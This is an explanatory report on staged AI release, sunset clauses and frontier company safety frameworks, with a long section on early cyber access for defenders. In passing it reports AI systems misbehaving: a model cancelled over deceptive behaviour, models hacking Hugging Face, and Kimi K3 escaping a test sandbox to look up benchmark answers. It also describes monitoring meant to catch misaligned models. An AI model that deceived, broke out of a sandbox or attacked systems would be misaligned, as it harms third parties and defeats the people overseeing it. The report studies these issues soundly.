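# Staged deployment and sunset clauses in frontier AI company policies: what they commit firms to and how they have been applied

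## What staged deployment, sunset clauses and usage policies are

Staged deployment means giving an AI model to successively larger groups of people, or unlocking its abilities in steps. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. A few companies build most of them: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta, and xAI (now SpaceXAI).

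Frontier AI companies publish two kinds of rules about their models. A safety framework sets out what the company will do about severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A usage policy sets out what customers may do. Companies can mostly rewrite both, so anyone who relies on a promise in them has to ask when it stops applying. Legislatures can settle this in advance with a sunset clause, which makes a rule lapse on a set date or event unless someone renews it. True sunset clauses seem rare in company policies, where promises tend to end in less orderly ways.

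### The path from internal use to retirement

AI models are usually used first inside the company that built them. This is called internal deployment, and it covers use by the company's own staff and systems, whether or not an outside release follows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most advanced systems are often first used this way, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on external releases. In the essay *Staged release*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, uses "deployment" to include use inside the company and "release" only when there are outside users. On that reading, a promise about what a company will do before "release" does not cover internal use.

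Next, independent evaluators, academics or government institutes test the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They depend on the company for access, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose the early users, partly so that auditors need not fear losing access after an unflattering result.

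In a limited preview, only selected outside organisations can use the model. Trusted access gives vetted users abilities that the company blocks for everyone else, and it can run alongside a public release indefinitely. OpenAI's life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, is an example. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a plan under which a university lab can get free ChatGPT seats but still needs "trusted-access approval" to use the model. At general availability, any customer who accepts the terms can use the model. At retirement, the company stops serving the model, and customers have to move whatever they built on it to something else.

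Companies skip stages, run several at once, or stop partway. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over deceptive behaviour.

All of this depends on the company keeping control of the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places staged release on a scale of six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can revoke a user's access. But if users can download the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, one approved user can pass them on to others. Stability AI ran into this problem in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion. It began with hosted access and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Once a company publishes a model's weights (an "open weights" release),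 it can never recall them and has no real power to retire the model.

### GPT-2, 2019

The best-documented early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or learned numbers, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam, so it released a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, as it explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

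OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, gives the reasoning. Larger models write more coherent text, so a smaller one gives a milder preview of what a larger one might do, and findings at one size can inform the decision about the next. The pauses also gave other researchers time to prepare defences and the public time to grow more sceptical of what it reads. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the models under special agreements. Cornell University looked at whether people believe machine-written text, the Middlebury Institute at use by extremists, the University of Texas at Austin at detection, and the University of Oregon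 at bias.

The research gave grounds for concern. The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four extremist ideologies, and it produced usable synthetic propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better. In Cornell's survey, readers gave the three larger versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest.

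OpenAI published the full model anyway. It argued that the last step in credibility was small and that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the larger jump, 0.65 points against 0.19, came with the 774-million version, which was already public. To check for misuse, the company had watched online forums, where it found talk of spam and phishing but no code. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. Nine months without strong evidence of misuse is also what one would expect whether the delay worked or GPT-2 had never been dangerous enough to need it. The experiment therefore could not settle the disagreement among researchers, recorded in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), over whether the original decision was a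 smart precaution or a publicity stunt.

The staged release of GPT-2 showed how little time one company can gain by acting alone. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had planned to do the same, changed his mind after talking with researchers. By November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, saying it wanted to give the field one complete test case.

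### From weights to access

For GPT-3, the next model, OpenAI kept the weights private and let people use the model through an API, a connection to software running on the company's servers, instead of repeating the procedure. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's study based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, treats the two releases as successive trials of new ways to share risky work.

Stein-Perlman observes that, for GPT-2, "staged release" meant publishing a weaker model before the full one and using the interval to notice problems. The term is still used for models behind an API, but it has no exact definition there. A company might offer a weaker version first, admit only a few users, or switch off some features, such as fine-tuning (further training by the customer).

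Staging access to a model, rather than the release of its weights, lets a company monitor use and withdraw access if needed. It can't withdraw weights once it has released them. But this newer kind of staging is harder to check from outside. Anyone could see which GPT-2 files were online in May 2019, whereas usually only the company knows how many organisations have a preview and what it learned from them before widening access.

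Stein-Perlman was "skeptical" that staging mattered much. He was writing in 2024 or earlier, when most new models were small steps beyond existing ones. He thought a company that tested thoroughly, left a margin for error and monitored use well would gain little by releasing models slowly. But he thought staging would matter more once a modest advance could enable catastrophic misuse, or if a company did those other things badly, and his impression was that no company yet did all of them very well. New models can no longer be assumed to be small, harmless steps. By late September 2026, according to Engadget, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

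### Staging for safety, price or capacity

Many staggered releases have nothing to do with danger. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers paying $200 a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had meant to include the $20 tier from the start but had run short of GPUs, the chips that run such models (TechSpot, 2025). OpenAI then extended access to the $20 tier over several days, because opening it to everyone at once would have required a very low usage cap, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman tweets delay to ChatGPT-4.5 launch*. BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* reports that heavy demand from the top tier later delayed ChatGPT Agent for cheaper plans.

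OpenAI's Dots are harder to classify. A Dot is an agent that keeps working between conversations, on its own cloud computer, in whatever apps the user has connected. The rollout went as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Dots |
|---|---|
| September 29 | Adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans, by gradual rollout; Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK excluded; a beta for Enterprise customers |
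| November 19 | Also a small number of subscribers to Plus, the $20 plan, and all Business Standard users |
| December 2 | Also Plus subscribers generally; for the first time, users on eligible plans in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK |

Before OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers, the cheapest individual plan that included them cost $100 a month, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*. Free users still don't have access, and OpenAI gave no date for them when it opened the Plus tier, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* and Gulf News' *From finding deals to tracking bills*.

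Starting small is sensible for software that acts inside people's accounts, and OpenAI did learn from the early users of its Dots personal agents. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) includes a post in which Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for ChatGPT, welcomed their "continued feedback", though the improvement he singled out was in how well Dots take the initiative. OpenAI limited access by charging $100 a month, which excludes people with less money but does little to stop people with bad intentions. Labs that want GPT-Rosalind, by contrast, have to win approval.

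One way to distinguish kinds of staged deployment is by what would have stopped the next stage. In August 2019, OpenAI said that partners' findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 could change its release plan. For GPT-4.5, the constraint was a shortage of chips. OpenAI's announcements about Dots named no condition for stopping the rollout, so the staging looks commercial, with any safety benefit from starting with fewer users being incidental.

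### Four ways a commitment ends

In legislation, a sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless lawmakers vote to keep it, whereas an ordinary statute stays in force until they repeal it. The US Congress passed a ban on assault weapons in 1994 with a ten-year limit and did not renew it, so the ban lapsed in September 2004. Several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 also had an end date, but Congress extended them and later made most of them permanent.

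A company's commitment can end on a date, on an outside event, on a competitor's act, or by the company's own amendment.

Expiry dates are common in commercial terms. When OpenAI launched Dots, for example, it promised that using them would not count against subscribers' allowances for one month. Expiry dates are rare in safety promises, and they differ from review dates. In February 2019, OpenAI promised to discuss its GPT-2 strategy publicly again in six months, and it did so without anything expiring.

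An outside event is typically a new law. For example, the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 were to last until regulation covered the same issues. A competitor clause can loosen or tighten a company's duty depending on what rival developers do. The idea behind such clauses is old. One factor OpenAI weighed before publishing the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 was how soon others were likely to replicate the model and publish it themselves.

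A company can amend its policy without any triggering event, ending a commitment by publishing a new version that omits it. People sometimes wrongly call this a sunset, but the old text set no end date or condition, so outsiders could not have foreseen the change. Competitor clauses are closer to amendment than they first appear, because the company itself usually judges whether a rival has met the clause's condition.

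### Usage policies, and what the law adds

A usage policy is part of the contract between a company and its customers. It lists forbidden uses, typically weapons development, sexual material involving children, fraud and hacking, and often sets extra conditions for sensitive fields such as medicine or law. For models it hosts, the company can enforce the policy with automated filters, human review and, ultimately, account closures. If it releases a model's weights, it can include the same rules in the licence, but it cannot see who breaks them, and Solaiman notes that users who download a model can more easily remove its safety controls. A usage policy mainly restricts customers and includes very few commitments about the company's own conduct, which the safety framework covers.

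Companies began writing safety frameworks voluntarily, but two laws have since given these frameworks some legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework. The law prescribes the topics but leaves most of the substance to the company. A company can still amend its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

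The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, so it must still comply with the Act but can show that it does so by other means. Signatories agree to adopt and follow a framework and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, which Ziosi and colleagues note must include their reasons for deploying it. The Code also calls for a safety margin when companies judge whether a risk is acceptable, which Ziosi and colleagues found companies often leave out. Much of this material goes to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary. The Code lists staged access as one example of a safeguard, but neither the Code nor SB 53 requires companies to release models in steps.

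## When giving defenders a model first reduces harm

An AI model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who maintain the software and anyone who wants to break into it. The argument for giving maintainers a head start is that fewer flaws will remain by the time attackers have an equally good model. This applies mainly to cybersecurity, because a fix removes the flaw once users install it, whereas a few weeks' warning does much less against a biological weapon, for example.

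The software industry already gives defenders a different kind of head start. A researcher who finds a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use) normally tells the vendor privately and publishes the details later, customarily after 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is eroding this protection. Attackers with a good model can find the same flaw on their own, and they now need hours instead of days or weeks to turn a published fix into an exploit (a working attack). The company that builds the newest model can still decide who gets it first.

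### What a head start assumes

Mozilla's work on its web browser, Firefox, is a well-documented case of defenders using early access. By Anthropic's count, its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in February 2026, more than all sources reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla then tried the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. With it, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities before any public release, according to Landolt and colleagues. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months.

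Those figures count repairs, and nobody knows how many attacks the repairs prevented. Mozilla is also an unusually capable defender. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives half the credit to its own improved techniques for steering the models and filtering out their false alarms. A less practised organisation might spend much of a short head start learning such techniques.

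A head start reduces harm only if defenders fix the flaws they find and get users to install the fixes. They must finish before attackers gain access to the model through a leak or can use a rival model of equal ability.

### The game in *The Oracle's Gambit*

Landolt and colleagues model the release decision as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. An AI lab commits to a release date, and then a defender and an attacker compete over one to three software flaws for up to 48 rounds, each representing a week.

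For each flaw, the attacker is in one of three states: it has found nothing, it has detected the flaw, or it has an exploit ready. The defender has five states because it must detect the flaw, build a patch, test it and ship it. Each week, each side tries one step on one flaw. The chance of success depends on which model that side has, except that shipping a tested patch always succeeds.

Attackers can still exploit a flaw after its patch ships, because users install patches gradually. In the game, it takes nine weeks for all users to install a patch, based on an industry average of 63 days. An attacker with a ready exploit can use it every week, doing one unit of damage each time while nobody has the patch and less as more users install it. The attacker can also locate the flaw by comparing the patched software with the old version, without having to discover it independently.

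The lab chooses how many weeks to keep the new model from the attacker. With zero weeks, both sides get it at once (public release). With one or more, the defender gets it immediately and the attacker stays on the previous model until the window closes (pre-release). The lab can also withhold the model from both sides throughout (embargo). Its payoff is:

*payoff = defender's welfare − (weekly cost of delay × weeks withheld from the attacker)*

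Welfare here is minus the sum of the expected damage and a small penalty for the defender's work. Landolt and colleagues solve the contest for every possible window, working backwards from the last week, and then pick the window with the highest payoff.

The success rates come from a panel of five "experts", all of them personas played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which estimated them from published test results. For Opus 4.6 the panel put the weekly chance of turning a known flaw into an exploit at 14%, and for Mythos Preview at 26%. The chance of building a patch rose less, from 24% to 31%. Adding up the average wait at each step gives a rough picture of the race over a single flaw, leaving aside the shortcut through shipped patches:

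| Attacker has | Defender has | Average time to an exploit | Average time to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model makes both faster but doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks, whereas giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. Landolt and colleagues therefore say that the gap in capability between the two sides matters more than the level. In their full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview barely improves the defender's welfare (from −13.79 to −13.22), while the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker only Opus 4.6, welfare improves to −9.47 and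 the frequency falls to 0.26. An embargo doesn't create a gap either, because both sides keep using the older model.

They attribute the attacker's lead to the defender having more steps to complete, but that can't fully explain it. The panel estimated that a defender with GPT-4o would take 35 weeks on average to ship a patch, while an attacker with the same model would take 39 to produce an exploit. The attacker pulls ahead only with later models because, by the panel's estimates, models improve faster at writing exploits than at writing patches. So the harm from equal access depends on what each new model is good at, which a company would have to measure for each release.

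### The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

Landolt and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on the panel's guesses by redrawing the success rates at random, within the range of the panel's disagreement, 150 times for each step from one model to the next. Each run covers a single flaw. The ranges in brackets span the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Step | Draws in which pre-release was best | Median window, weeks | Gain in defender's welfare over public release | Attacks averted, mean |
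|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 87.3% | 25 (8 to 36) | 4.06 (0.15 to 8.43) | 41% |
| o4-mini to Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.3% | 19 (9 to 25) | 2.94 (0.00 to 5.56) | 32% |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 11 (2 to 15) | 1.31 (0.00 to 2.71) | 14% |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 95.3% | 12 (9 to 15) | 2.17 (0.66 to 3.66) | 23% |

The case for pre-release is most consistent for Mythos Preview, though the average benefit was larger for the two earliest steps. With two flaws in the game instead of one, the best window for Mythos Preview doubles to 24 weeks, and the frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.27. This doubling is a good reason not to read the window as advice about dates, and Landolt and colleagues say they have identified a strategy, not a precise duration.

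The 95.3% also warrants caution because the random draws vary the success rates but not the weekly cost of delay, for which no public data exist. Landolt and colleagues set that cost at 0.05, within the range where a limited window had performed best in a trial run with made-up capabilities. When they tried other values for the Mythos Preview step, pre-release remained the best choice across the range they examined, though its best length changed. One language model also played all five experts, so their disagreement probably understates how wrong they could all be.

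A more basic limit is that Landolt and colleagues assume most of what a head start needs in practice. In their game, a single defender sees every move the attacker makes and responds as well as possible. The attacker never gets the new model early, and there are no other labs. Their paper leaves competition between labs and differences among defenders to future work. The result therefore shows only that going first helps defenders if their access stays exclusive and they use it well.

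### How an early rival shortens the window

An illustrative calculation shows how much those conditions matter. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws, and defenders with early access fix 10% of the remaining flaws each week. After eight weeks, about 430 are left (1,000 × 0.9⁸). If an equally capable open-weight model appears after four weeks, attackers can use it to find the flaws that are still open, about 656 (1,000 × 0.9⁴).

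Slow patching reduces the benefit of early access about as much as early rivals do. If defenders fix 5% of the remaining flaws each week, 663 would remain after the full eight weeks. If they fix 10% a week but half the flaws are in software whose maintainers have no access, about 715 remain. Even at 10% a week with full access, the number of fixes falls from 100 in the first week to 48 in the eighth. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, each week of delay harms the lab by the same amount, so at some point the lab does better by opening the model to everyone.

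The calculation counts a flaw as closed once someone has written a fix, which overstates the benefit to defenders. Until users install a fix, attackers can use it as a guide to the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and it built working exploits from 8 of them on its own. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code. These attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers used an open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, to attack six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, working from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Releasing many fixes during a head start can therefore leave people who update slowly worse off for a while. In the blog post *a year to fix security*, jyn argues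 that finding and fixing the flaws is now feasible and that deploying the fixes is the hard part.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Defenders' head start ends permanently when an equally capable open-weight model is released, because nobody can recall it. How long that takes is hard to estimate, because the result depends on which test is used to compare the models.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models from most of 2025. On short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. On long simulated break-ins, it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven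 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

The gap in general ability looks shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score and the release of the weights of an open model that matches it. On that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3. Such scores may overstate the ability of open models, however. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

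The evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is mixed. AISI's figures shrank, but Epoch AI's estimates for general ability grew from about three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026. Dborin's *Prediction* extended one trend line until the lag reached zero, on December 3, 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag might grow to nine months, as the United States restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips and American labs make it harder to copy their models by training on their answers.

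For now, open-weight models seem to trail closed ones by roughly three to seven months. The 24-week window in *The Oracle's Gambit* is about five and a half months, so a company that followed it could see an equivalent open-weight model released before the window ends. Raschka measures the lag from a closed model's public release, so defenders with a preview have a longer head start than that figure suggests. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps it saw in April 2026. Those jumps came from both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which suggests that a rival's closed model may end a head start before any open model does.

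### What two Chinese companies did

Moonshot AI announced in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* on October 23, 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro was available immediately in its apps and through its API, and that the weights would follow by November 4. The 12-day delay in releasing the weights gave defenders no head start, because attackers could sign up just as easily, so the window was zero weeks in the terms of *The Oracle's Gambit*.

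Moonshot instead tried to make the model less useful for hacking by removing cyberattack material from its training. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks and a version without those cuts solved 90.5%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the public still received a far better hacking model than Moonshot had offered before. The company's stated aim was only to avoid pushing out the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. K3.1 Pro met that aim by Moonshot's count, since the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7%. But this kind of limit rises whenever another developer releases a stronger model.

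Z.ai gave defenders a brief head start. In August 2026 it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws, and let selected security partners use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for as long as they use the models most capable of such work, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out. At the illustrative rate of 10% a week, defenders would close 190 of 1,000 flaws in two weeks. Companies take 63 days on average to remedy a flaw, so many fixes for flaws found in those two weeks would have reached users only after attackers could download the model.

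### Who is left out, and who benefits

A head start protects software whose maintainers have access to the model. Moonshot argues, according to The Indian Express, that open weights let many more organisations inspect their own systems, including old ones that get little attention. An open model can also run entirely on a defender's own machines, which matters for those who can't send their code to an outside company. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concludes that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

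Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated in the same article. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. He is right that availability is not the same as use. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about openness: people who lack the computers and expertise to run an openly licensed system still can't use it. A hospital with no security team gains little directly from either approach. It depends on its suppliers to find flaws and send it fixes, which is a reason to choose early users by how many people rely on their software. But the objection stands for competent maintainers of small projects, who are also excluded and could use the model if they had it.

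Early access also gives the chosen users a commercial advantage. A software company with a preview can fix its products and train its staff while a smaller competitor waits, and the competitor then faces attackers with its own flaws still unfixed. The AI company decides who gets this advantage, and it may prefer large customers. It also has a financial interest in describing freely available models as dangerous, as jyn remarks about Anthropic while agreeing with its warning. Letting a neutral body choose the early users would prevent favoritism better than a promise of fairness from the company.

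Admitting more defenders would reduce both problems, but it makes leaks more likely because each added organisation brings more accounts that someone can steal or resell. The company can close such an account, but an attacker who has already used it still knows about any flaws the model found. Access also lets customers train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers, a practice called distillation. Wider access therefore gives rivals more answers to train on and may help them match the model sooner, which would end the defenders' head start. It makes sense to begin with the maintainers whose fixes protect the most people, then add others as fast as the company can check them and monitor their use.

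### The case for early, broad release

The best argument against holding a model back is that real use reveals failures that testing misses. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations. A preview with 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas 10 million conversations would reveal it about ten times. Selected partners also tend to be skilled and cooperative, so they may never try the odd or hostile things the public will.

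Widening access in steps addresses most of this. It reaches the same 10 million conversations, only later, and it gives the company a chance to stop after the first bad case instead of the tenth. Stein-Perlman's *Staged release* also suggests that a company could get around the problem of friendly testers by admitting some users it has no reason to trust, but few enough to watch closely. He also proposes that companies first release new frontier models without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A company that doesn't watch its early users, or doesn't act on what it sees, delays everyone else's access for little benefit.

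Early release is also a poor way to learn about deliberate misuse. Attackers don't report what worked, so the company may find out only from the victims. If the weights are open, it also can't correct the mistake. Moonshot had planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July 2026. Constantin reports that the model came under scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox (an isolated environment for experiments) to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could take that into account in K3.1 Pro, but not in the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

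## What company safety frameworks require before each stage of release

The safety frameworks of the large AI companies mostly call for adequate safeguards before a company releases a dangerous model, and they let the company choose how to move from internal use to general availability. They seem to contain no rule for staged release that specifies in advance which models the company will hold back, for how long, and what would end the wait.

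The oldest of the main texts is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now at version 2, dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17, 2026, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced its 2025 framework the same month. xAI published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025.

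In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main safety document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the rewrite became more urgent because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level of danger. No successor seems to have appeared by early December, so version 2 still applies.

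### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

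In biology, a model counts as High if it gives a novice real help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It counts as Critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

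For self-improvement, a model is rated High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is rated Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI sustain, for several months, a pace at which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

OpenAI requires tight security around a model with High capability during development. Before deployment, it also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model with Critical capability, it requires such safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model.

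If a High model's main danger is misuse by customers, OpenAI can avoid most of that danger by keeping the model in-house and protecting the weights. But withholding a Critical model doesn't make it safe, because it could do serious damage from inside the laboratory. OpenAI lists the hacking of its own infrastructure among the harms at this level, and it says its approach must hold up against malicious insiders and against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. With self-improvement, new abilities could arrive faster than the company's existing oversight could catch the risks.

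The Hugging Face incident shows that a check at release comes too late for some of these risks. Axios describes the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems as unreleased. Models may also execute code and use tools during training, so they can act on the outside world before anyone has decided to deploy them.

The weakness of the Critical rule is that OpenAI never wrote down what would satisfy it. The Preparedness Framework describes security and safeguards only for High models. For Critical ones, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified a suitable standard. In 2025 the company wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra* (2026), apparently with the 2025 version of the framework still in place.

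In an August company post, OpenAI said it now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

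OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further by arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This was a proposal, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

### Before a company's own staff use a model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets looser rules for internal use than for release. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, but its examples of covered internal systems are limited to agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability. If such a system reaches the High capability level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before using it on a large scale. For a model that is High only in biology or self-improvement, the specific guidelines call only for tight security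 before internal use.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomes the framework's attention to misalignment during internal use but objects that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against it. OpenAI may also require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model is High in any category and can carry out a severe attack over a long series of steps without human direction. But it lists this under "potential response", so it can choose something else.

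OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. By November 2026, the company was describing a more orderly process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each transition. These reviews are the clearest barrier between stages that OpenAI has described, but they appear in a post and not in either framework.

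Anthropic sets no test that a model must pass before staff can use it. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments. Anthropic must later explain in a public report how it decided to use its riskiest internal models and whether the decision still looks reasonable. That gives staff a reason to decide carefully, but the public learns of a bad decision only after the model is in use.

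Anthropic's policy lists stronger measures for models that could automate AI research. The company says it will keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. This commitment is weaker than the word "will" suggests, because the list summarises plans from elsewhere, including the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic says "are not hard commitments".

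Google and Meta also wrote rules for internal use in 2025. Version 3.0 of Google's framework, released in September, extended the review of safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Meta's framework allowed only a core research team access to a high-risk model until the company had reduced the risk.

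### Before selected outsiders get access

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework sets separate conditions for starting a limited preview. OpenAI counts a preview as an external deployment, so a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before the first outside customer gets access.

However, those safeguards can depend on who the customers are. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that people will not misuse a model: that they can't get dangerous help from it, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. One argument may be enough if it covers every plausible route to severe harm. The company can therefore give vetted security researchers a model that would be too dangerous for the public, without first making the model refuse dangerous requests.

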